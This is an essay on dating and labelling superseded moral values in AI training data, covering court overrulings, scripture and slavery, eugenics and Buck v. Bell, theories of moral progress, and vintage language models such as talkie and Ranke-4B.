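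Outside the Supreme Court, many more decisions need tracking. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and says that detecting overturned cases automatically is still an unsolved problem. Recognising single sentences that change the law is a smaller task. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes OVERRULE, a dataset in which attorneys marked such sentences by hand. A classifier trained on it could search a large corpus, using labels from lawyers instead of a chatbot.

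A lapsed statute can still be the right one to apply. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that courts generally use the version in force when the relevant events happened. If a tenant broke a lease in 2019 and Parliament changed the law in 2021, the old version usually applies. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions on German statutes to test for two errors, applying a repealed rule to new events and applying a new rule to old ones. They concluded that a reliable system must treat the period of validity as a hard constraint, by first finding the date of the events and then using only the version that applied.

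Moral data would benefit from the same two dates, a start and an end. The label "lapsed" is too crude for a rule that governed people's choices for a century because it omits when the rule applied. A student who asks why a wife stayed with a violent husband in 1850 needs the law of 1850. Including both dates would help that student as well as someone asking what to do now.

### What the Pile of Law took from the courts

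Courts also have rules about what they publish, and Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Pile of Law* that AI developers learn from these rules how to filter data. They argued that judges and lawmakers have spent a long time publicly weighing openness against harm, while AI developers mostly improvise. They also assembled about 256 gigabytes of English legal text from 35 sources, including opinions, contracts and legislative records.

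Developers can apply some of the courts' rules directly. For example, almost every legal system the team examined hides children's names and bank account numbers. Other rules depend on context, so the team tried to learn them from officials' past decisions. The US immigration appeals board publishes some applicants' names and replaces others with initials. A small model trained on the board's decisions predicted which it would do, scoring about 80% on a standard accuracy measure. Mentions of asylum or torture made initials more likely, and mentions of crime made them less likely.

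Courts distinguish using a slur from reporting one. Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to insult anyone with a racial epithet, but a judge in a discrimination case often spells out what a supervisor called an employee. A filter based on a list of forbidden words would delete quoted evidence as well as insults.

Henderson and colleagues ran four automatic toxicity filters on Supreme Court opinions to show how badly such filters can misjudge legal texts. A sentence from *Dred Scott* stating that a free Black man whose ancestors were enslaved is not a citizen received toxicity probabilities between 0.26 and 0.54. A passage from *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 decision against bans on interracial marriage, scored between 0.52 and 0.94 because the Court had quoted the ban before striking it down. In civil rights cases, the share of sentences that the filters flagged rose sharply between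 1950 and 1970, when the courts were dismantling segregation.

Such a filter could therefore delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*, partly because the older judges wrote formally and partly because a court must state a bad rule to reject it. Current language models would probably classify these passages more accurately than the filters of 2022 did, but then what counts as a rejection would depend on a present-day AI system.

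### One Bible on both sides

Change happens differently with scripture, as the American dispute over slavery shows. Leviticus 25 lets the Israelites buy slaves from the nations around them and leave them to their children. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, relied on such passages in 1841 to argue that God had approved of slavery. Theodore Dwight Weld had argued in *The Bible Against Slavery* (1837) that the servants of ancient Israel were not slaves in the American sense, and had cited Exodus 21, which sets the death penalty for stealing and selling a man.

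Defenders and opponents of slavery could even cite the same biblical letter, in which Paul sends Onesimus back to his master, Philemon. Defenders pointed out that an apostle had returned a runaway, while opponents cited the verse in which Paul asks Philemon to receive Onesimus "not now as a servant, but above a servant, a brother beloved". Abraham Lincoln said in 1865 that the two sides read the same Bible and prayed to the same God.

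Southern Baptists formed their own convention in 1845, after northern Baptists refused to appoint slaveholders as missionaries. In 1995 the convention passed a resolution that repudiated slavery and apologised for racism. Leviticus 25, which permits slavery, was in their Bibles both times, and no edition carried a note that the passage had lapsed. The change is visible only in what the members preached, resolved and did.

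A model could learn of this dispute only from the sermons and pamphlets, in which each side cited verses that the other avoided. Weld's and Stringfellow's books are old enough to be in the free archives, but a corpus that stops at 1930 would not include the 1995 resolution.

Some religious bodies issue something close to an amendment. In 2018 Pope Francis had the Catholic Catechism revised to call the death penalty inadmissible, though Genesis 9 still says that whoever sheds a man's blood shall have his own blood shed by man. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints prints its 1890 declaration against plural marriage in the same volume of scripture as the older revelation that permitted it. But many communities have no central authority to make such a statement, and a congregation may simply stop preaching on a verse.

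### Languages in which scripture is much of the text

English readers can compare a Bible verse with millions of other books, but in many smaller languages a Bible translation is among the longest digitized texts. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, gives the example of MADLAD-400, a dataset drawn from the public web. Its developers audited a preliminary version with 498 languages and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 and of Jehovah's Witnesses' material in 37. They reported no significant amount of Quran text in any.

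Researchers use Bible translations mainly because they are convenient. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, translators take great care over it, and its numbered verses let a program match a sentence in one language with its translation in another. Hutchinson examined 88 research papers on language technology that used or discussed the Bible, and 48% concerned Indigenous languages. The papers rarely mentioned that people hold the text sacred.

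A corpus built from a Bible translation has two defects as moral data. A missionary society often paid for the translation in order to win converts, so the text records what outsiders wanted the speakers to believe, and the speakers' own stories and customs may be missing. The date of the translation can also be misleading. If a team finished translating Leviticus in 1995, a program that labels each document by year would file its slave laws under 1995, and there may be no commentary in that language to show that the laws are far older.

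Hutchinson cites the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who considers the encounter of missionary religions with Indigenous cultures to be cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but is too strong for others. Some communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missionaries' Christianity in their own way. He recommends asking the communities concerned, which would also be the best way to find out which parts of a translated text they live by.

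### The believers' objection

Many believers would object to labelling a command of scripture "superseded", because they hold that God's authority does not depend on how many people currently agree. The word also has a painful history, since supersessionism is the doctrine that the Christian Church replaced the Jews as God's people. An Orthodox Jew may see even a label meant only to record what most people reject as another claim that Jewish law has expired.

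Part of this objection is that a label such as "widely rejected" depends on whose views are counted, and a developer in San Francisco may count the people nearby. Rules about modest dress, the Sabbath or lending at interest would look lapsed in one survey and entirely current in another that covered people who still follow them.

A Christian might also say that abolitionists corrected a misreading by the churches that defended slavery, rather than outgrowing the Bible. Historians can dispute this for particular verses, but labelling the verses themselves as superseded in a data pipeline would mean siding against Weld, who quoted them to fight slavery.

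The objection is much weaker for a rule that no living community defends, such as the permission to buy foreigners as slaves. It also doesn't rule out recording facts about readers. A developer could attach "Southern Baptists in 1845 read this as permitting slavery; their convention repudiated slavery in 1995" without judging what the verse means or whether God is its author. Such a note takes more work than a single word, but a believer and an atheist could both accept it as accurate.

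### What a pipeline could use

| Marker | What a pipeline could do with it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or amendment of a statute | Attach start and end dates from an official register | Dead laws still in print, like Alabama's marriage ban |
| Explicit overruling | Match cases to the Constitution Annotated's list | Rejection in other words, as in *Brown*, and silent replacement, as in *Gayle* |
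| Commercial citator flags | Add them under licence | Slave cases that the services do not flag |
| Slave-case labels and the Citing Slavery Project's list | Mark where a precedent arose | Whether slavery shaped the rule |
| Dated statements by religious bodies | Link them to a passage and a named community | Change that happened only in preaching and practice |

Most of these uses need no language model, so they would not add AI contamination. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of checks on whether cited clauses are still in force, includes a simple lookup program without a language model for comparison. The program reports a clause as lapsed if and only if a registry of amendments marks it as superseded at the date of the case. Any mistakes come from the registry, where a person can find and correct them.

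Looking up rulings would not identify outdated rules that courts and churches never ruled on, such as the household manual's assumption that the husband decides about the doctor's bill, or a court clerk's indifference to a stabbing. By 1900 most American states had passed laws giving married women control of their own property. A pipeline could date all of those laws correctly and still fail to mark the manual's page as outdated, because its author still expected wives to obey after the law had changed.

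## How can a superseded value be told from one that is only out of fashion?

A registry can supply the date of a law on married women's property, but someone has to judge whether the household manual's advice that wives obey is outdated. People may have refuted an old value, or they may only have abandoned it. Around 1900, well-mannered visitors left calling cards, and many people thought that a wife should obey her husband. Few people now leave calling cards or defend that view of marriage, but nobody showed that calling cards were a mistake. People stopped using them as telephones spread. A filter that removed every value people no longer hold would treat calling cards and wives' obedience alike, and it would also remove any good value that people had merely let lapse.

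Telling the two apart requires some idea of what makes a moral change an improvement, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Accounts of moral progress

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends this view with historical evidence. Every country has outlawed slavery, women have won the vote, and Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He sees these changes as moves towards liberalism, by which he means an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence. If each change had its own economic or political cause, it would be a coincidence that they all went the same way. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people have slowly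 come to see it.

He claims that in each period a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors, not that anyone sees the whole truth at once. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Such people are often writers, professors or leaders, so their views spread, and the next reformers start from there.

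If Huemer is right, the long and worldwide decline of a value is evidence against it. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) replies that the changes were not independent. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality influenced one another, governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, and industrial economies gave many countries similar problems to solve. People had also disputed slavery long before abolition succeeded. Hopster follows Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists could not win until wage labour offered a workable alternative.

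Cofnas (2019) gives a more sceptical explanation in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*. He argues that most people dislike being abused and demand better treatment once they have the power to get it. People also find it easier to empathise with others as life becomes safer and more prosperous. He thinks neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so an old value's defeat may show only who gained influence. This removes the worldwide trend as evidence for moral realism, though Cofnas accepts that it doesn't disprove realism.

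In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) sets aside whether moral truths exist and treats moral progress as solving problems. One kind of problem is exclusion, in which people ignore the complaints of those they oppress. Another is false consciousness, in which the oppressed accept society's view of them and don't complain. A wife who believed the household manual would be an example. Kitcher's remedy is a conversation that represents everyone affected. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* adds that he expects participants to open their hearts to one another's needs as well as exchange reasons.

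Kitcher's principles, listed in Kellogg's review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022), also require participants to rely on the best information available. A change counts as progress if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations. One commentator on Kitcher's book objects that moral progress has mostly been a history of power, and Kellogg quotes a documentary's line about women's suffrage: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." Kellogg thinks that neither conversation nor power explains how people change settled habits and preferences.

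In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell concentrate on one type of progress, the widening of the group whose interests count. They argue that humans evolved a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, and that the social environment determines which develops. In *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), they trace exclusion to signs that outsiders are a threat. The threat need not be real, because people pick up beliefs about outsiders from one another, and they describe how leaders can persuade a safe population that it is in danger. This kind of progress can therefore be reversed. Hanno Sauer objects in *Butchering Benevolence* that this account makes inclusion unrealistic under harsh conditions, where it matters most. Cofnas points out that the theory doesn't explain the oppression of women, whom men never regarded as a dangerous outside group.

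### Four tests

These accounts don't give a developer a list of refuted values, but they do suggest four questions to ask about an old view.

| Test | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Did the view rest on a false belief about the world? | Its holders may have had other reasons |
| Exclusion | Did it depend on ignoring people it affected? | Someone has to decide who counts as affected |
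| Open argument | Did it lose when its opponents could answer freely? | The winners may only have had more power |
| Better information | Would its holders have given it up if they had known more? | Nobody can ask them |

The exclusion test comes from Kitcher and from Buchanan and Powell. The open argument test fits Kitcher's conversations and Huemer's view that reformers usually come across better in debate. Hopster mentions that apparent moral disagreements often turn out to be about facts, which is the reason for the factual error test. The better information test is also needed because people sometimes attach a false belief to a view they hold for other reasons, and keep the view after someone corrects the belief.

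A sceptic such as Cofnas could use all four tests, since they are about history. His only objection would be that the results don't prove a value false.

### Slavery

The acceptance of slavery has been refuted if any value has, but factual error explains only part of what was wrong with it. American defenders of slavery falsely claimed that Black people were naturally unfit for freedom. But many societies practised slavery without the American theory of race, and Aristotle thought war was a just way to acquire slaves. American slaveholders also acted as if they knew their claim was false, since laws against teaching enslaved people to read would have been unnecessary if those people couldn't learn.

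The exclusion test gives the clearest answer. Slavery could not have continued if enslaved people had been given an equal say in it, and its defenders made sure they had none.

Defenders of slavery also avoided open argument where they could. Starting in 1835, Southern postmasters held back abolitionist mail, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. This suggests they feared the argument, but it also means the argument was never fully open. The United States then ended slavery through a war, so the outcome doesn't show which side reasoned better.

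More information would probably have changed few slaveholders' minds, because they saw every day what slavery did. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points out that white Southerners were right to say that abolition would damage their economy. Their mistake was to think this damage could outweigh the wrong of slavery. A filter that removed only views that failed all four tests might therefore keep the defence of slavery.

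### Eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and by the 1920s many scientists, doctors, feminists, social reformers and conservatives supported it. *A Civic Biology*, the textbook at issue in the 1925 trial of John Scopes for teaching evolution, described families with supposedly hereditary defects as parasites on society. A reader in 1930 trying to identify modern views might have listed eugenics with evolution and votes for women.

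Eugenics is a hard case for anyone who trains a model on text from before 1931. A page on eugenics often sounds like public health, with tables and references to the latest research, so it doesn't put a reader on guard the way an old-fashioned page on wifely obedience does. The free corpus contains writing from the years when eugenics was most respectable and almost nothing from the decades when people turned against it.

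In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution where her mother also lived. Officials called Buck, her mother and her baby daughter "feeble-minded", a loose label they often applied to women who were poor or had a child outside marriage. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the nation sometimes asks its best citizens for their lives, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who already sapped its strength. Otherwise, he wrote, the country might be "swamped with incompetence". Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts this kind of language, which presents a powerless group as a threat.

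Much of the factual case was wrong. Buck's daughter Vivian made the honour roll at school before she died at eight. Buck said she became pregnant because her foster parents' nephew raped her. What officials called feeble-mindedness was not one condition with one hereditary cause.

Some scientists also saw early on that sterilisation would work very slowly, even if a single gene were responsible. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit a gene from both parents, and let *q* be the gene's share of all copies at that place in the genome. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, the condition affects *q*² of the population. If nobody with the condition has children, the gene's share after *n* generations is

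*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*)

If one person in 100 has the condition, *q* is 0.1. Reducing that rate to one in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years, because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. But the rate would fall by about 17% in the first generation alone, as was pointed out in 1924 by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who continued to support sterilisation.

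The factual error test is not enough here. Holmes relied on the factual claim that Buck's children would be a burden, and on the moral claim that a state may take away a person's chance to have children to benefit everyone else. Refuting the factual claim leaves the moral one intact. A model that had learned only that the genetics of the 1920s was crude might endorse forced sterilisation once the genetics improved.

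The exclusion test addresses the moral claim directly. Buck's lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses on her behalf. Doctors later sterilised her sister Doris, telling Doris the operation was for her appendix. Doris and her husband tried for years to have children, and she learned the truth about half a century after the operation. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, and hardly any of them had a part in the public argument for the laws.

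That argument was fairly open among people who could publish. G. K. Chesterton attacked the movement in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), and Clarence Darrow, who had defended Scopes, did so in a magazine article in 1926. Both texts are now in the public domain, so a pre-1931 corpus contains good arguments against eugenics. But those arguments didn't prevail. Some 30 states passed sterilisation laws, and support fell sharply only after Nazi Germany had sterilised about 400,000 people and murdered many disabled patients. Some American programmes still continued into the 1970s. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, so a pipeline that relied on a list of overruled cases would treat it as sound.

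By the time eugenics lost its reputation, people had seen what officials did once the law let them decide who was fit to have children. Hopster counts historical experience as a source of insight into which norms lead to suffering. So I think the explanation that eugenics was discredited by association with the Nazis, without being refuted, underrates what people learned.

The better information test gives mixed results. The psychologist Henry Goddard's 1912 book on the "Kallikak" family did much to spread fear of hereditary feeble-mindedness, but he withdrew some of his main claims in 1928. Fisher knew the calculations and did not change his mind. Holmes told a friend that the *Buck* decision had brought him near "the first principle of real reform", so he might have conceded Carrie Buck's case and kept the principle.

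People who reject forced sterilisation can still disagree about other questions of heredity. Some parents, for example, choose to screen embryos for a fatal disease, with no official forcing them to. Many people accept this, but some disability campaigners object. Labelling eugenics only as "superseded" would make this disagreement look settled.

### What grown children owe their parents

Under a strong version of filial duty, a son hands over part of his wages and an unmarried daughter gives up a job to nurse her father. Many people in Britain and the United States now expect much less, but the law in some places still imposes a form of the duty. Singapore passed a law in 1995 that lets elderly parents claim support from their children, and since 2013 Chinese law has required children who live apart from their parents to visit or contact them often. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court made a son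 pay his mother's nursing-home bill of about $93,000.

Part of the apparent decline may come from changed circumstances. Hopster notes that the same moral principle can lead to different verdicts in scarcity and in plenty. An old labourer in 1890 whose children sent him nothing might end up in the workhouse. State pensions, which Britain began to pay in 1909, made that less likely. A family today could agree with a family in 1890 that nobody should leave an old parent in want, even though it meets that duty mostly through taxes instead of by giving the parent part of its wages.

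The old duty rested little on factual error, apart from the belief that daughters were natural nurses. Exclusion played a larger part, because families often decided that a daughter would stay at home without asking her what she wanted. Present habits can fail the same test, since an old man in a care home may have had little say in an arrangement that suits everyone else.

Filial duty wasn't clearly refuted either. Children moved to cities for work, and pensions and nursing homes replaced some of the support they had given their parents. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children don't owe their parents repayment for past sacrifices, and that any duties come from the friendship between them. Many Confucian philosophers disagree. A father in 1890 might well have released his daughter from nursing him if he had known that a trained nurse would come, but he would probably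 still have been hurt if she never visited.

Filial duty therefore contains at least two values. The demand that a daughter give up her own life fails the exclusion test, but the expectation that children will pay attention to an old parent has only weakened. A developer who removed filial duty as a whole would lose both.

### Who judges what is obsolete?

All these verdicts depend on present judgements. To apply the exclusion test, someone has to decide whether animals, fetuses or future generations count among those affected, and people disagree about each. A developer with millions of pages would use a present-day model to apply the tests. That model learned about most old views from modern writers who reject them, so it would tend to find the errors and exclusions those writers describe. It would be less likely to find errors in views that its training had taught it to favour.

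Kitcher's procedure is still partly circular. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), which uses his theory as its test case, explains that we learn what an ideal procedure looks like by studying paradigm cases of moral progress. Someone must first decide which cases count as progress. A person who doubted that the expansion of women's opportunities was progress would have no reason to trust a procedure based partly on that example.

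Huemer recognises a similar problem. If our moral beliefs come from our culture, we can't use them to prove that our culture is especially good at finding moral truth. He answers that the beliefs came from a reliable process, in which reformers gradually correct their society's errors. Eugenics is a problem for this answer because many of its supporters were the sort of educated, influential reformers he relies on. He could reply that the trend he describes runs over centuries and that eugenics was a temporary departure from it, but a filter built during that departure would have reproduced its errors.

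If a publisher in 1927 had asked leading scientists and judges to remove obsolete moral views from a library, they would probably have kept the case for eugenics and might have removed Catholic objections to it as superstition. Pope Pius XI issued the encyclical *Casti Connubii* on 31 December 1930, the last day before the present public-domain cutoff. It denied that governments may sterilise people who have committed no crime, and it also told wives to obey their husbands. A developer who deleted every document demanding such obedience today would also delete this condemnation of forced sterilisation.

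Buchanan and Powell argue that because humans are fallible, we should be wary of any account that fixes the content of moral progress. A permanent list of superseded values would be such an account, and it could contribute to value lock-in even if every entry seemed right at the time.

### Williams's unknown catastrophe

Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. His first argument is that almost every past society has done so, and he doubts that ours is the first generation to have got everything right. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they crucified people and kept slaves.

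He also argues that we could be wrong about many things, including animals, prisons, abortion, foreign wars and duties to the poor, and often in either direction. Suppose we are 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions that our practice is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that none of the 15 practices is catastrophically wrong is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

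The result depends heavily on how the 15 possible errors are related. If no two could occur together, their probabilities would add up to 75%, but if one underlying flaw would make us wrong about all or none of them, the chance of any catastrophe would be only 5%. Williams considers his figures conservative because he thinks a full list would be longer and some of the probabilities higher. Nobody has measured these probabilities, though, and the argument depends on moral realism, which Cofnas and Hopster would not accept.

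If Williams is even roughly right, people may have been wrong to drop some values that now look obsolete. One item on his list, that over 800,000 American couples a year break a solemn promise by divorcing, would be familiar to a Victorian preacher. His argument doesn't establish whether the preacher was right about divorce. Old books also don't help with errors that nobody had noticed at the time.

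Williams wants societies to make faster intellectual progress and to keep their policies easy to change. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, it would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. He recommends laws that expire unless people renew them. A developer who keeps a list of superseded values could likewise require a review of each entry by a set date.

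Some of Williams's other proposals show how old text might correct a present-day writer. He would consider directing medicine towards keeping people productive, and away from prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the old and dying, if this would speed up progress. He admits that such measures might later need reversing. Holmes also asked people he considered unproductive to give something up for a better future. A sermon from 1890 on honouring one's father and mother would contain an objection that deserves an answer, even if the preacher was wrong about much else.

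A developer can still treat the wrongness of slavery as settled. Williams's argument from history starts from the judgement that slavery and crucifixion were terrible wrongs, and anyone who gave up that judgement would lose the evidence for being humble about the present. Also, a 5% doubt about each of 15 disputed questions doesn't increase the doubt about a sixteenth. Huemer, who expects further moral progress, still holds that "we know at least some ways that we should not act".

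A settled moral question is worth reopening when someone brings a new relevant fact or a complaint that nobody had heard. Kitcher's moral inquiries begin with such complaints, and he adds regular reviews because people who have accepted a low social position may not complain. The old defences of slavery contain no new facts or unheard complaints, since abolitionists knew them well and answered them. A father's letter from 1890 about being old and alone might contain an unheard complaint, if few people now ask old men what their lives are like.

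## What happens to a model's values when it learns from old texts?

A model trained on a father's letter from 1890 about being old and alone would also learn from thousands of other pages, many of which contain rankings of the races or instructions for wives to obey. What the model learns from them depends partly on the rest of its training data. Some developers have trained models on only old text, and others have fine-tuned a modern model on a small amount of it. Most often, old books are a small part of a huge modern corpus.

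A model can also pick up an old view in three senses. It can predict or report the view, such as what a household manual of 1900 advised about money. It can express the view when a user asks for an answer in the manner of 1900. Or it can base its advice on the view without being asked to, as when a woman asks whether to accept a job in another city, never mentioning the past, and the model tells her to let her husband decide. Historians want models that can report old views, and teachers may want ones that express them on request, but hardly anyone wants an everyday assistant that bases its advice on them.

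### Models trained only on old text

These senses are hard to separate in a vintage model because it has learned almost only old views. Even its answers to everyday questions reflect those views.

Some researchers want models to take on the attitudes of old texts. In 2024 Varnum, Baumard and colleagues proposed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that behavioural scientists use models trained on historical text. *Time Machine Experiments* describes such models as possible stand-ins for participants from populations that nobody can study directly any more. For example, a psychologist could put Gallup's survey questions to a model trained on texts from the 1880s. The proposal's stated hope, quoted in *Chronologic*, is to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the texts.

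Several teams have since built models of this kind. Luo and colleagues list most of the English ones, and *Wieszcz-XIX* adds three in Polish.

| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | British, 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | Polish, 1800–1918 | 0.35 billion |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (largest version) | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion |
| GPT-1900 | English, up to 1900 | 3.3 billion |
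| Ranke-4B | Five cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion |
| talkie-1930 | English, before 1931 | 13 billion |

A team at the University of Zurich trained the Ranke-4B models from scratch on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. They are named after Leopold von Ranke, the 19th-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain the models' purpose using the Munich Agreement of 1938. A historian who studies the agreement can't forget the Second World War or the Holocaust, and careful prompting can't remove that knowledge from a modern language model either.

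Göttlich and colleagues want training to preserve the period's moral outlook. They write that their models more reliably reproduce the "beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments" of a period, and they hope to extend measures of people's attitudes to times before surveys existed. Removing the prejudice from the 1913 model would make it useless for this purpose. But their essay gives no figures for how faithfully the models reproduce moral judgments, and refers readers to the project's online repository for detailed results.

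A researcher could ask the models with 1933 and 1946 cutoffs whether a state may sterilise people it considers unfit, and see whether the answers changed over the years in which Nazi Germany did this. Any difference would probably understate the change in new writing, because the text available by 1946 includes everything from before 1933.

According to daily.dev, a site for software developers that summarises the repository, the team plans to publish its training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the models), along with a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content. Outside tests of the models' morals would depend on that release. When Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with other vintage models in June 2026, they described Ranke-4B but did not test it.

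Other developers report that their models did absorb the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* warns that its Polish models produce antisemitic statements. Their training corpus consists mostly of periodical issues, so the models learned from the arguments of the day as well as from literature. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, warns of views on gender, ethnicity and social rank that offend people today.

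Such a model does not necessarily give a fair picture of its period, since it inherits the gaps in the archives. *Chronologic* adds that a model may understate the differences between documents, and cites Thierry Poibeau's doubt that modelling texts amounts to modelling their writers' minds. Varnum and colleagues' simulated participants would therefore need checking against real evidence from the period, which is scarcest where the models would be most useful.

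### Which year is talkie in?

A 1930 cutoff sets the latest date of a model's training text, but an answer may reflect an earlier period. Benjamin Breen (2026) reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply named Herbert Hoover as president, which fits 1930. Another said that the president was Mr. Buchanan and that Mr. Lincoln would probably succeed him.

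This matters a great deal for moral questions. Slavery was legal in much of the United States when Buchanan was president, and had been illegal for over 60 years when Hoover was. If talkie can place itself in either presidency, its answers about what a master owes a servant may reflect quite different societies. A researcher who asks once and reports the reply as "the view of 1930" could be off by 70 years.

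The wording of a request also affects which period the answer resembles. When Breen asked for a poem in more modern language, talkie produced something close to the style of the 1920s, and an 18th-century tone brought back an older rhyme scheme. A question that begins "Ought a wife" might draw on earlier decades than one that begins "Should a married woman". Researchers studying talkie's morals should therefore ask each question in several wordings, with and without a stated year, and report how much the answers vary.

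Post-training is partly responsible. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides pulled the chat version towards late Victorian manners, though the base model knows about the 1920s. One of those manuals dates from 1859, close to his median. He suggests training the same base model on other kinds of text, such as Old Bailey testimony, which would give it different habits of speech and different assumptions about what counts as a sensible answer. I expect the moral advice would change too. A model trained on etiquette books might tell a daughter how to decline her father's demands politely, while one trained on court testimony might ask her exactly what he did and when.

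Breen also asked 70 copies of talkie for their age, profession and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, many of them living in London, with professions that included physician, journalist and gentleman. So the model's default viewpoint is roughly that of the people who could get published.

### Twelve questions for talkie

*Time Machine Experiments* comes closest to a moral survey of a vintage model, although it is really a study of people living now. From about 420 questions in Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, it selected 12 that would have made sense before 1930 and turned each into an unfinished sentence. For example, Gallup asked in 1936 whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Talkie had to complete a sentence about such a woman taking a job, first with a verdict and then with a reason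 after "because".

For each sentence, the team sampled many completions, removed any that were incoherent, circular or hard to follow in present-day words, and kept one of the rest, favoring talkie's most frequent position. In the experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain chatted with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model, and tried to guess how it had completed four of the sentences.

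Beforehand, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind, honest and good than people do today. The group that talked to talkie lowered its rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group lowered its rating only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. Readers evidently found talkie's verdicts harsher than they had imagined the past to be.

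This is good evidence about the readers, but only weak evidence of what people believed in 1930. The two models also differ in fluency and style. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. Removing completions that a present-day reader would find hard to follow could also remove the most unfamiliar moral reasoning, which a historian would most want to see.

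A true survey would question talkie hundreds of times, in several wordings, and report how often it took each position. Even then, the polls available for comparison are all later than the model's cutoff. The question about married women dates from 1936, after years of mass unemployment in which many people objected to a second earner in the family. If talkie had disagreed with the 1936 public, the model could have been wrong, or opinion could have changed since the model's cutoff.

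### A modern model in period costume

Most people who want a Victorian opinion will ask a modern chatbot. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well that works. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They then dated the results with a smaller model they had trained to estimate when a text was published.

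GPT-4o's continuations mostly read like 21st-century prose. The team compared the continuations' estimated dates with those of the real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. GPT-4o's divergence was 0.310 with one example passage in the prompt and 0.350 with 20. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, had a divergence of 0.006. Its continuations made less sense than GPT-4o's but sounded like the period.

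That result no longer holds for style. In *Chronologic*, which the same three researchers and others published in September 2026, GPT-4o's answers read on average as 79 years too modern, while those of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, were off by 4 years. Newer models also use information about who is supposed to be speaking. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the wrong speaker or publication for each question, its score for writing suitable passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 out of 100.

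A model can get the decade right and still get its morals wrong. *Chronologic* found that recent models exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present norms. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in the real texts didn't, and their women are too pious. If a user asks what a mother in 1880 would have told a daughter who wanted to leave home, the reply may therefore contain more scripture and duty than real mothers' letters did. It draws on real knowledge of the period, but also on what people today find quaint or shocking about it.

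The models can often distinguish their imitations from authentic answers. When the team showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside the authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. They have learned more about the past than their imitations show, so a model's imitation of an old view can be a poor guide to what it has learned about that view.

*Chronologic* also tests knowledge more directly, by comparing the probability a model gives an authentic period answer with the probabilities it gives wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did best among the open models tested this way. The team suggests that, with a model that did very well on this test, a researcher could take a sentence of advice from a 1910 conduct book and see how its probability changes with the stated year, country or kind of book. This might show that behaviour conduct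 books still condemned was ordinary in novels. No model has yet scored well enough to support this experiment.

### A little old text in a modern model

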